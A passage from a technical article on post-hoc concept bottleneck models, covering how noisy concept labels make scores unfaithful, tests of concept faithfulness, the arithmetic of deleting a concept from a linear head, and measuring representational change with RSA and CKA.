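Label-free CBMs avoid this shift by learning from the task's own images, which CLIP labels. VLG-CBM also uses the task's images but labels them with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts, and marks a concept as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence. Mistakes in these labels are the second cause of unfaithful scores.

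Let c̃ be the label from the other model, c* the true label and ĉ the score after training. For a broad class of losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, training stops when E[(ĉ − c̃) f_j] = 0 for every number f_j in the embedding. The gradient of the true loss at that point is proportional to

E[(ĉ − c*) f_j] = E[(ĉ − c̃) f_j] + E[(c̃ − c*) f_j]

The first term on the right is zero, which leaves the average product of the labelling error and the feature. This is also zero if the labels are correct or if their errors cancel out for every feature. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects the texture of water. Its errors correlate with the water features, so the "boat" direction comes to represent water.

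Two measures have been proposed for each concept: the average size of the labelling error, and the absolute correlation between that error and each feature. When both are large, the concept's score may not mean what its name says. The correlation alone can miss a problem because it subtracts the averages first, so a labeller that overstates a concept by the same amount in every image gets a correlation of zero. Both measures require true labels for at least a sample of images.

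Random mistakes do less harm. If someone flips a quarter of all yes-or-no labels at random, the average label is still 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. The errors don't simply cancel out. They correlate negatively with the concept and with any feature that encodes it, because every flip moves a label away from the truth.

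On Elements and on the first 50 bird concepts, the labelling errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had statistically significant correlations with the backbone's features. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no such pattern.

### The Elements experiment

Elements consists of simple objects that each have a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The true concept labels and the rule that turns concepts into classes are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small backbone on images with several objects, froze it, and used it for a new task with one object per image and 36 classes.

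They learned PCBM directions from four kinds of images with correct labels: the task images, images in which all objects share the concept, images in which at least one object has it, and visually unrelated images such as abstract patterns. They also trained models on the task images with imperfect labels. For every model, they compared the usual learned head with a head that applies the true rule. If the scores measure the concepts they are named for, the second head should work just as well.

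| Source of the concepts | Similarity to true direction | Concept accuracy, training images | Concept accuracy, task images | Class accuracy, learned head | Class accuracy, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, task images | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PCBM, all objects share the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PCBM, at least one object has it | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
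| PCBM, unrelated images | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Label-free CBM, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP labels | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free CBM, DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO labels | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned head scored at least 0.99 in every row. When the concepts were learned from unrelated images, the true rule scored 0.21, even though the directions had been 98% accurate on the images used to learn them. The usual precaution of testing a direction on held-out images from its own collection would not have revealed this failure. With VLG-CBM, the true rule scored 0.04, barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing.

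In the second row, concept accuracy is only 0.70 even though the direction is almost perfect and the true rule works, probably because the direction ranks the images correctly but the threshold between "present" and "absent" is in the wrong place. In the third row, accuracy is higher on the task images than on the training images, perhaps because a concept is easier to detect when an image contains only one object.

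Similarity to the true direction is a poor measure of accuracy for the models in the last four rows. The model trained with random noise has a similarity of 0.02 but identifies 98% of the concepts correctly. If embeddings occupy only part of the space, two very different vectors can give the same scores on every real image, because the parts of the vectors outside the occupied region have no effect. The noise-trained model's 0.75 on the training images is also not a concern, since perfect predictions would disagree with a quarter of the flipped labels.

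VLG-CBM has the most puzzling result, with a concept accuracy of 0.85 but a class accuracy of 0.04. Most concepts are absent from any single-object image, so a model can have high concept accuracy while rarely detecting the concepts that are present. But naming the class requires the correct shape, colour and texture together. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that the detector, Grounding DINO, struggled with these concepts, and they attribute this to its training on natural photographs. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, but those two labels aren't enough to identify an object. It may well do better on photographs, so 0.04 may not be typical of VLG-CBM.

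The experiment also casts doubt on one of the proposed measures. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labellers by the average correlation of their errors with the features, where lower is better. Grounding DINO ranks first at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. With the true rule, the order is reversed, with 0.04 for Grounding DINO, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.78 for DINOv3, so an engineer who relied on the correlation alone would have picked the labeller with the least usable scores. This evidence isn't conclusive, because there are only three labellers, their correlations are similar, and VLG-CBM also differs from the other two models in its training method.

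### Absent and misplaced concepts in photographs

Photographs of real objects give similar results. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared CLIP's scores with concept labels defined by experts. On the bird dataset, a classifier built on the scores identified species with 75.84% accuracy, but concept accuracy was only 24.43%. On AwA2, a dataset of animals with 85 concepts, classification accuracy was 90.14% and concept accuracy was 49.02%. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all its body parts, so a mostly red bird with black wings could get a high score for red wings. Training an extra layer with a few labelled examples per class raised concept accuracy on the birds to 63.53%.

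In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) collected images that separate a concept from its class. For a concept that belongs to one class, such as a body part of a particular animal, they used three groups of images: the class with the part visible, the same class with the part not visible, and another class that never has the part. A score that tracks the part should be high only for the first group.

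| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the images without the concept scored higher on average than those with it, so 0.50 is no better than chance. CLIP's score depended far more on the class than on whether the part was visible. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which may raise their scores, so the comparison probably overstates the failure somewhat.

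They then tried to keep only the part of the score that comes from the object's location, by giving more weight to the CLIP components that respond in the right place. On ImageNet, the chance that an image with the concept scored higher than one without it rose from 0.495 to 0.596, which is still weak detection. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, from 73.55% to 72.80%.

Models that use scores learned from labelled images can also rely on concepts that are absent from the image. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) proposes metrics for checking this and applies them to a PCBM with 112 bird concepts. Its concept existence metric counts how many of the concepts that contribute most to a prediction, measured as weight times score, are labelled as present in the image. The most important concept was present in only 49.3% of test images,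 and in 55.4% of correctly classified ones. For an American redstart with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

These percentages partly reflect the head's weights. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of images. A concept with a negative weight and a negative score adds to the total, because their product is positive. In that case the model uses the absence of a white throat as evidence for a redstart, which is reasonable, but the metric counts this as a failure. The 84.3% is therefore better for judging the scores, and the 49.3% is better for judging how a list of "important concepts" would mislead a reader.

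The concept location metric tests where in the image a concept's score comes from. The backbone computes a grid of features and averages them over all positions to get the embedding, so taking the dot product of the features at each position with the concept direction gives a heat map whose average is proportional to the concept's score. The metric checks whether the centre of the relevant body part lies in the hottest region of the map. Aysel and colleagues could match 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part.

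With a region covering one twelfth of the image, the most important concept was in the right place 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8.3% for a region placed at random. With a region covering half the image, the figures were 59.0% and 50%. The map for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole body, and Midavaine and colleagues likewise found that concept maps highlight the entire object instead of the specific part. A misplaced heat map doesn't prove that a score measures something other than the named concept, because each position in a deep network can draw on a large area of the image.

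Hiding the body part a concept refers to gives more direct evidence. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) blurred that part and measured how far the concept's score fell. They tested concept embedding models, which are related to the original concept bottleneck but represent each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores fell by just 0.034, which was 0.017 more than when the researchers blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. These models aren't post-hoc, but the audit also cites a result by Jeon and colleagues for label-free CBMs, whose scores kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

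The same audit shows that labels can be part of the problem. The standard bird labels give every image of a species the same concepts, even when some are not visible. These labels agree with annotations of individual images on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that predicted only the concepts visible in each image would therefore reach about 82% concept accuracy against these labels, but the concept bottleneck models in the audit reached almost 95%. To do so, they had to recognise the species and infer its typical concepts.

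Saralajew and colleagues confirmed this with a model that computes each score from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which let them trace the score to its source. When they trained it on species-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked in the right place 80% of the time and scores for body concepts 18%. The head identifies the species, so the model had learned to use it as a proxy for the body, wings and tail. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. Deleting "striped wing" from a model trained on species-level labels could therefore remove evidence about the head.

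### Checks with and without concept labels

An engineer without concept labels for the task can start with a random baseline by replacing the concept bank with the same number of random directions, refitting the head with the same penalty, and repeating this for several random draws. If the real concepts barely outperform the random ones, the model's accuracy is not evidence that the scores mean what the concept names say. The names may still be right, since even the faithful PCBM on Elements did no better than the heads learned on unfaithful scores.

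The next check is for covariate shift between the concept images and the task images. For each concept, the engineer trains a linear classifier to separate the concept images from unlabelled task images, then computes a distance d from the classifier's error on held-out images. If several image collections are available for "dog", the one with the lowest d is the safest choice.

Blurring also works without a labelled dataset, as long as someone can outline the dog in a few dozen photographs. The dog score should fall clearly more when the engineer blurs the dog than when they blur an equal area elsewhere. The engineer needs the second blur for comparison because blurring makes an image unnatural, which may itself change the score.

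Labels allow stronger tests, and a few hundred are enough if the engineer plans to delete only one or two concepts. For "dog" and "table", the sample should include tables with and without dogs, and other objects with and without dogs. The tables without dogs have to come from outside the training set, because every table in it appears with a dog. Comparing scores within a class, as Kazmierczak and colleagues did, shows whether the score depends on the dog or the table. The engineer should also report accuracy separately for images with and without the concept, because average accuracy can be high even when the score almost never detects the concept. With 100 images in a group, an observed accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

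If the concept labels came from CLIP or a detector, the engineer can use the same sample to measure how large the label errors are and whether they correlate with the backbone's features. With a thousand features, about 50 correlations will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the test needs a correction for multiple comparisons. If experts have a written rule for assigning classes from concepts, the engineer can also apply it to the scores and compare the result with the learned head, as in the Elements experiment.

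A score that fails these tests needs a new direction before deletion, preferably one learned from labelled task images. Deleting the faulty score might still change many predictions, but nobody could attribute the change to dogs.

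## Deleting a concept from the concept vector

Once the dog score has passed such checks, deleting it is a small edit. With a linear head, the effect can be calculated by hand.

### What a deletion subtracts

For each class k, a linear head adds up the weighted scores and a constant. The total is also called a logit:

z_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj s_j

Setting score i to zero removes one term from the sum:

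z_k′ = z_k − w_ki s_i

Dropping column i from the table of weights without refitting has the same effect. The logit falls if the weight and the score have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. For example, deleting "dog" raises the logit for "motorcycle" if the "motorcycle" weight for "dog" is negative and the dog score is positive.

The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Deleting concept i reduces the gap between classes k and l by (w_ki − w_li)s_i, so class l overtakes class k when this amount exceeds the original gap. A concept with the same weight for both classes has no effect on the choice between them, however large that weight is.

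Suppose a model has only two classes, "table" and "sofa", and both constants are zero. A photograph of a table with a dog gets these scores:

| | Dog | Wood | Legs | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Weight for "table" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.88 |
| Weight for "sofa" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.94 |

The logit for "table" is 1.20 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 1.88, and the softmax gives "table" a probability of 72%. Deleting "dog" subtracts 1.20 from "table" and 0.24 from "sofa", which leaves logits of 0.68 and 0.70. The answer changes to "sofa", but with a probability of only 50.5%. Wood and legs barely distinguish the two classes in this photograph, so the original answer depended almost entirely on the dog.

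### Pruning one class and rescaling its other weights

If the engineer prunes "dog" for "table" only, "table" falls to 0.68 and "sofa" stays at 0.94. The model again predicts "sofa", by a wider margin than after deletion, because "sofa" keeps the 0.24 it gets from the dog. The choice still depends on the dog score. Each unit of that score favoured "table" by 0.8 before the edit and now favours "sofa" by 0.2. The choice is independent of dogs only when the two weights are equal, and deletion guarantees this by setting both to zero.

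Another limitation is that Yuksekgonul and colleagues edit only positive weights. In a model with more classes, the class "stove" might have a negative weight for the concept "dog". Pruning "dog" for "table" leaves that weight unchanged, so a dog in the picture still lowers the score for "stove", which favours "table".

When Yuksekgonul and colleagues also rescale the edited class's other weights, they multiply them all by one factor. If P is the set of pruned weights and R the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight becomes

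w̃_i = w_i (1 + ‖w_P‖₁ / ‖w_R‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This restores the total size of the class's weights. In the example, the pruned weight is 1.0 and the remaining weights also add up to 1.0, so the factor is 2. The weights for wood and legs become 1.2 and 0.8, the logit for "table" becomes 0.96 + 0.40 = 1.36, and the answer is "table" again.

A second photograph shows the same table without the dog. Its dog score is zero and its other scores are unchanged.

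| Edit | With dog: table / sofa | Answer | Without dog: table / sofa | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.88 / 0.94 | table | 0.68 / 0.70 | sofa |
| Pruning "dog" for "table" | 0.68 / 0.94 | sofa | 0.68 / 0.70 | sofa |
| Pruning and rescaling | 1.36 / 0.94 | table | 1.36 / 0.70 | table |
| Deletion | 0.68 / 0.70 | sofa | 0.68 / 0.70 | sofa |

Pruning alone can't correct the second photograph, because a weight has no effect when its score is zero. Rescaling corrects it by doubling the weights of wood and legs for "table", but this can cause new errors. For example, suppose a photograph of a sofa has scores of 0 for dog, 0.4 for wood and 0.9 for legs. The unedited model correctly predicts "sofa", giving it 0.74 and "table" 0.60. After pruning and rescaling, "table" rises to 1.20, so the model predicts "table" instead.

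When an edited model does better on tables without dogs, the improvement may come from increasing the remaining weights rather than from removing "dog". Yuksekgonul and colleagues found larger gains from pruning with rescaling than from pruning alone. An engineer can separate the two effects by doubling the weights for wood and legs while leaving the dog weight unchanged. The rescaling factor also becomes extreme when the pruned concept dominated the class. If that concept held 90% of the total weight, the remaining weights grow tenfold.

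Whether pruning is the right edit also depends on where the error lies. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of a photograph that a model labels "barbershop" because it scores highly for "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign is visible. Setting the entry for that concept and class to zero corrects the label. But a barbershop sign is good evidence for a barbershop, and the error is in the score. Making the edit permanent would remove that evidence for photographs of real barbershops, so it is better to correct the score for this one image.

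### Replacing a score with zero or with its average

Setting a score to zero makes the prediction independent of the original score, but the head still receives a value, and what that value means depends on the model:

| What the head receives | What zero means |
|---|---|
| Projection onto a concept direction (PCBM) | the embedding is at right angles to the direction |
| Standardised score (label-free CBM) | an average amount of the concept |
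| Logit of the concept | the concept is as likely to be present as absent |
| Probability of the concept | the concept is absent |

Zero means "absent" only in the last row. In a PCBM with SVM directions, the boundary between images with and without the concept lies at a score of −b/‖c_i‖², where b is the SVM's constant term, and this score can be well above or below zero.

With CLIP scores, zero lies far outside the usual range. In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) plotted the "pointy-eared" scores of cats and cars and found two overlapping humps, with cars at lower scores than cats and neither hump centred on zero. For the bird parts in the previous section, setting the average score to zero lowers it by more than five times the difference in score between photographs that show the part and photographs of species without it.

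A common alternative is to replace the score with its average s̄_i over a set of images, which gives

z_k′ = z_k − w_ki s_i + w_ki s̄_i

Setting the dog score to s̄_i gives the same result as setting it to zero, plus a fixed amount w_ki s̄_i for each class k. With either method, the image's own dog score no longer affects the result, and an engineer can convert one method into the other by adjusting b_k.

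That fixed amount can still change the model's prediction. Suppose one in five training photographs contains a dog and has a dog score of 1.2, and the rest score zero. The average is 0.24. Replacing the dog score with 0.24 gives 0.68 + 0.24 = 0.92 for "table" and 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75 for "sofa", so the model predicts "table". With zero, it predicted "sofa". In this example, any replacement value above 0.025 produces "table".

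Researchers who switch off parts of language models also choose between setting a value to zero and setting it to its average. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that zero can be so unusual for a component that it acts as a strong signal, and argues that the average better represents missing information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that the average removes only what varies between inputs and preserves what is constant. For the dog score, the constant part is a small bonus for "table" on every image. This bonus comes from the biased training set, so an engineer who wants to remove the bias completely may not want to keep it.

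*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. One plausible reason is that many units in such networks are often exactly zero, so zero is a normal input for the next layer. This reason wouldn't apply to PCBM scores, which don't tend to be exactly zero.

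A third option, resampling, replaces the score with that of another, randomly chosen image. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) considers this probably the most principled method, because every replacement is a value that really occurs. It also points out that resampling averages the effects of many replacements, while the other method inserts one average value. With a linear head, the two methods give the same logits on average, but they can give different answers. In the example, inserting the average dog score of 0.24 always yields "table". Resampling yields "table" one time in five, when it draws a score of 1.2, and "sofa" four times in five, when it draws zero. The resampled answers are more realistic, because there may be no image in the dataset with a dog score near 0.24.

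*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that minimises the model's loss. This keeps the damage from inserting an arbitrary value as small as possible, but it requires labelled images. On a biased training set, the best constant may also favour the biased class.

To test what the head would answer if the dog score were typical of an image without a dog, the natural replacement is the score's average over task images without dogs. The labelled sample from the earlier checks provides this average. Koh and colleagues used a cruder version for their bird models, whose heads take logits. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly zero, so they represented an absent concept by the 5th percentile of its training logits, a choice they call ad hoc.

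None of these replacement values is correct for every purpose, so a report of a deletion should state which one the engineer used. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets a useful example by running its main experiments with zero and repeating them with the average. The deletion test in *CLIP-QDA* uses only averages. It replaces the scores of the most important concepts one after another and stops at nine by default, because a concept vector with too many replaced scores no longer resembles that of any real image.

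### Models in which one concept moves the others

Deleting a concept in a PCBM does not change the other concept scores. If the "dog" score drops to zero while "fur" and "tail" stay high, the concept vector describes an unlikely image. Several research groups have built models that adjust the remaining concepts, mostly to make user corrections more efficient.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the cost of corrections. A standard bird model needed an average of 13 per image to get from about 68% to 90% accuracy, with each correction covering a group of related concepts. Much of this work is redundant, since a bird with white wings is also more likely to have a white belly. They therefore train a small network v that takes the partly corrected concept vector c̃ and predicts the true values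 of all concepts. The final value of concept i is

u_i = c̃_i if the user has corrected concept i, and v(c̃)_i otherwise

so the network can't overwrite what the user entered. It can be an add-on to a finished model, whose own weights stay frozen. After each round, the user corrects the concept whose updated probability is closest to 0.5.

On the birds, realignment cut the concept prediction error to a tenth after 11 corrections, compared with 23 without it. On AwA2, the animal dataset, this took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. The gains in classification were smaller. The bird model reached 93.9% after about 16 corrections instead of 24, and the animal model reached 98% after 12 instead of 19. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with eight concepts, the concept predictions improved only slightly. Singhi and colleagues attribute this to the small number of concepts and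 their noisy labels. Another likely reason is that the bird and animal datasets assign the same concepts to every image of a class, so a few corrections narrow down the species, which determines all the other concepts. CelebA's concepts are labelled image by image, which makes them harder to predict from a few corrections.

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an explicit statistical model instead of a second network. They take a finished concept bottleneck model, freeze it, and add a module that estimates how the concept logits vary together. The logits then follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ, which comes from the original model, and covariance matrix Σ, which comes from the new module. If a user changes the logit of concept i from μ_i to η_i, the expected logit of every other concept j becomes

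μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii)(η_i − μ_i)

Suppose the dog logit is 2 and the fur logit is 1.5. The variance of the dog logit is 2, and its covariance with the fur logit is 1. A user who sees no dog lowers the dog logit to −3, a change of −5. The fur logit falls by half as much, to −1, and the probability of fur drops from 82% to 27%.

On the bird dataset, the only one tested, the module raised accuracy without corrections from 67.4% to 68.4%. Accuracy over the whole course of corrections, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.955 to 0.968. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. A stochastic model trained from scratch still improved faster over the first few corrections, which matter most in practice because users rarely make many.

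Their results also show how much the encoding of "absent" can matter. In one version, the researchers simulated corrections during training and represented "absent" and "present" by probabilities very close to 0 and 1. The overall score was 0.971 when they used the same encoding at test time, but fell to 0.904 when they used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's own predictions instead. No encoding was consistently best across all their models.

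Other designs use energy functions or causal graphs to link the concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the normal distribution to unnamed residual variables that carry information the concepts lack. Correcting a concept can then change these variables too. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, the model reached 68.2% accuracy, compared with 49.0% without residual variables. Correcting all 22 concepts raised the full model's accuracy above 90%. But with 500 residual variables and no simulated corrections during training, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy. A PCBM-h has no such link between its concept scores and its residual predictor.

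*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) describes the design closest to a linked deletion in a post-hoc model. Its backbone places images and concept names in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. Each concept has a cone. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre and have wide cones, which should contain the narrower cones of more specific concepts such as "dog" and "cat". A concept's score is exactly zero unless the image lies inside its cone. When a user suppresses "animal", the method also suppresses every concept it finds inside that concept's cone.

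The researchers tested this on misclassified images by suppressing concepts that contributed to the error but were absent from the image. Their model switched to the correct class for 19% more images than a label-free CBM with equally sparse scores. The two models also score concepts differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the linked suppression. Adding links from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, to the label-free CBM did not help. Only 101 of its 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet, and none of the most influential ones has a valid subordinate concept there.

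### What carries over from correction to deletion

All these methods treat a change in a score as new information about the image. When a user looks at a photograph and reports that there is no dog, fur becomes less likely, and the model should lower its fur score. Deleting the dog concept provides no such information, because the dog may be in plain view and the engineer only wants the head to predict without using the dog score. Lowering the fur score would then make a correct score wrong.

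The adjustment could do more harm when the concept is spurious. If every table in the training set comes with a dog, a dependence model learns that dogs and wood occur together. Suppose it lowers the wood score by 0.25 for each unit drop in the dog score. Deleting "dog" from the first photograph then reduces "wood" from 0.8 to 0.5, and the logit for "table" drops from 0.68 to 0.50. The deletion has removed legitimate evidence for a table because of the bias it was meant to correct.

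The normal distribution supports leaving the other scores alone. Deleting a score corresponds to ignoring it, which leaves the means and covariances of the others unchanged, whereas learning its value would change the expected values of the scores that correlate with it. For the same reason, the deleted dog score should not be estimated from "fur" and "tail". This estimate would be more accurate than the overall average, but it would restore much of the information the engineer had just removed.

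The reported reductions in the number of corrections needed don't apply to deletion either, since they come from experiments that replaced wrong scores with true ones. Singhi and colleagues found that their network worked less well when the concepts to correct were chosen differently at test time than in training. Deleting a correct score differs even more from its training. Both their network and the module by Hoffmann and colleagues also need concept labels for training, which the task images for a PCBM usually lack.

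The dependence models can still help an engineer decide what to delete. If "dog" has a high covariance with "fur", "tail" and "canine", these are candidates for deletion too. The engineer should judge each one separately, because in a biased training set "wood" could also have a high covariance with "dog". Covariance is symmetric, so it can't show which of "canine" and "animal" depends on the other. The cones of Uyterlinde and colleagues do capture this direction. An engineer who wants to remove all evidence about animals should also delete "dog", but one who wants to remove only dogs should keep "animal", which other classes may need.

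Overlap between concept directions is one kind of dependence that does justify changing a remaining concept's score. In the earlier example, the PCBM formula gave a fur score of 2, half of which came from the dog part of the embedding. Subtracting that half corrects for the overlap and doesn't require guessing whether the animal has fur.

The rule that protects a user's corrections is also useful after a deletion. If the model has a realignment network, a later correction to "fur" could lead the network to fill in the dog score again. The engineer therefore has to reset the deleted score to its replacement value after every update, or remove its column from the head.

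## Measuring how much the representation changes

Deleting "dog" removes one number from every concept vector. An engineer can measure the size of that change by computing how far a single image's concept vector moves, or by checking across many images whether those that were similar before the deletion are still similar after it. Erasure also changes the embedding, so in that case the engineer can apply both measurements to the embedding and the concept vector.

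Researchers mostly use representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare representations across many images. No published study appears to have applied either one to a PCBM's concept vectors before and after a deletion. But the formulas are simple enough to work out how a deletion would change their values, and a few studies have measured related edits, such as erasing a concept from a frozen backbone's features.

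### The change in one image

Let s be an image's concept vector before the edit and s′ the one after it. The two usual measures are the Euclidean distance and the cosine:

‖s − s′‖ = √(Σ_j (s_j − s_j′)²)

cos(s, s′) = ⟨s, s′⟩ / (‖s‖ ‖s′‖)

When deletion sets score i to zero, the distance is |s_i| and the cosine is √(1 − s_i²/‖s‖²). The photograph of the table with the dog has scores of 1.2 for dog, 0.8 for wood and 0.5 for legs, so its concept vector moves by 1.2 and the cosine is 0.62. The same table without the dog has a dog score of zero, so its vector doesn't move and the cosine is 1.

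Both numbers depend on the replacement value. If the engineer inserts the average dog score of 0.24 instead of zero, the first photograph's representation changes by 0.96 and the second's by 0.24. The head loses the same information either way, so a per-image distance means little unless the engineer reports the replacement value with it.

For erasure, the simplest edit subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along the concept direction. If u is that direction scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

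f′(x) = f(x) − ⟨f(x), u⟩ u

and it lies at a distance of |⟨f(x), u⟩| from the old one. Take the earlier embedding (3, 1, 2) with "dog" in the direction (1, 0, 1). Erasing "dog" gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), at a distance of 3.5 and with a cosine of 0.33. The concept vector changes too, and in more than one place. The dog score drops from 2.5 to 0, and the score for "fur", whose direction (1, 1, 0) overlaps with that of "dog", drops from 2 to 0.75. Deletion would have left the fur score at 2. The joint fit attributed exactly one part of this embedding to fur, so erasure has removed some of the fur along with the dog.

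### Distances between images

The squared distance between the concept vectors of two images, a and b, is a sum with one term per concept. Deleting concept i removes one term and leaves the others alone:

d′(a, b)² = d(a, b)² − (a_i − b_i)²

Deleting a score reduces the squared distance between two images by exactly the squared difference in that score. This holds whether or not the scores are correlated, and for any constant replacement value, because the constant cancels when one image's scores are subtracted from the other's. The result fails only if the edit also changes other scores, as a realignment network would.

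Suppose three images have the following scores for dog and wood: A has (1, 1), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 1).

| Pair | Squared distance before | Difference in dog score | Squared distance after deleting "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A and C now have the same concept vector, so any head that takes only this vector as input produces the same output for both. A and B both contain a dog, and the distance between them has not changed.

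The same identity holds for embeddings if erasure subtracts the component along u, in which case the squared distance between f(a) and f(b) falls by ⟨f(a) − f(b), u⟩². LEACE generally doesn't project orthogonally, so it can increase some distances between embeddings.

RSA summarises the whole table of distances in one number. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced it in neuroscience in 2008, where researchers use it to compare, for example, brain activity with the activity of a neural network. For n images, the engineer computes the distance between every pair before the edit and again after it. This gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, and the result is the correlation between them:

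RSA = corr( d(a, b), d′(a, b) ) over all pairs a < b

The correlation can be Pearson's, which uses the values, or Spearman's, which uses only their ranks. For the three images, the lists of squared distances are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1), and both correlations are 0.5.

Many studies build the table from 1 minus the cosine instead of the Euclidean distance. This is awkward for a deletion because cosines between images depend on the replacement value. Image B's cosine with any other image is also undefined once its only nonzero score is removed.

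### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare the layers of neural networks. The measure itself comes from earlier work on kernel methods by Cristianini and colleagues (2002) and Cortes and colleagues (2012). Put the concept vectors from before the edit in a matrix X, with one row per image and one column per concept, and those from after the edit in a matrix Y. Subtract from each column its average. Then

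CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the inner products between every pair of images, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. It runs from 0 to 1. The main difference from RSA, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, is that CKA compares similarities by their dot product where RSA uses a correlation or cosine.

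For the three images, the centred dog scores are (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and the centred wood scores are (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The squared entries of YᵀX sum to 5/9, ‖XᵀX‖ is √10/3 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 2/3, which gives a CKA of 0.79. RSA gave 0.5 for the same deletion, so CKA scores can't be compared with RSA scores.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the corresponding one. With linear CKA, it was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, the best measure outside the CKA family. This is good evidence that CKA can match corresponding layers in separately trained networks, but the test didn't cover detecting the loss of one feature from a single network.

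CKA stays the same when a representation is rotated, shifted or multiplied by a single number. Deleting a concept by setting its values to zero therefore gives the same CKA as setting them to their average, since the results differ only by a shift. Swapping the dog and wood columns gives a CKA of 1 because rotations don't affect it, even though a head trained on the original order would now make many mistakes.

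Stretching a single column changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because the directions in which a representation varies most tend to be consistent across networks and useful for many tasks. They also proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation can't distinguish representations with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. In a PCBM, however, the scale of a score is partly an artifact of the scoring formula. Concepts that are hard to separate get smaller scores, so they count for less in CKA regardless of how the head uses them.

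### Why one deletion barely lowers CKA

With uncorrelated scores, CKA after a deletion depends only on the variances. Let v_j be the variance of score j over n images. Then XᵀX is a diagonal matrix with the entries n·v_j. Deleting score i turns column i of Y into zeros, so YᵀY has the same diagonal except for a zero in position i. YᵀX is identical to YᵀY, because the remaining columns haven't changed and don't correlate with the deleted one. Therefore

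CKA = n² Σ_{j≠i} v_j² / ( n √(Σ_j v_j²) · n √(Σ_{j≠i} v_j²) )

 = √( 1 − v_i² / Σ_j v_j² )

With 100 concepts of equal variance, this is √0.99, or 0.995.

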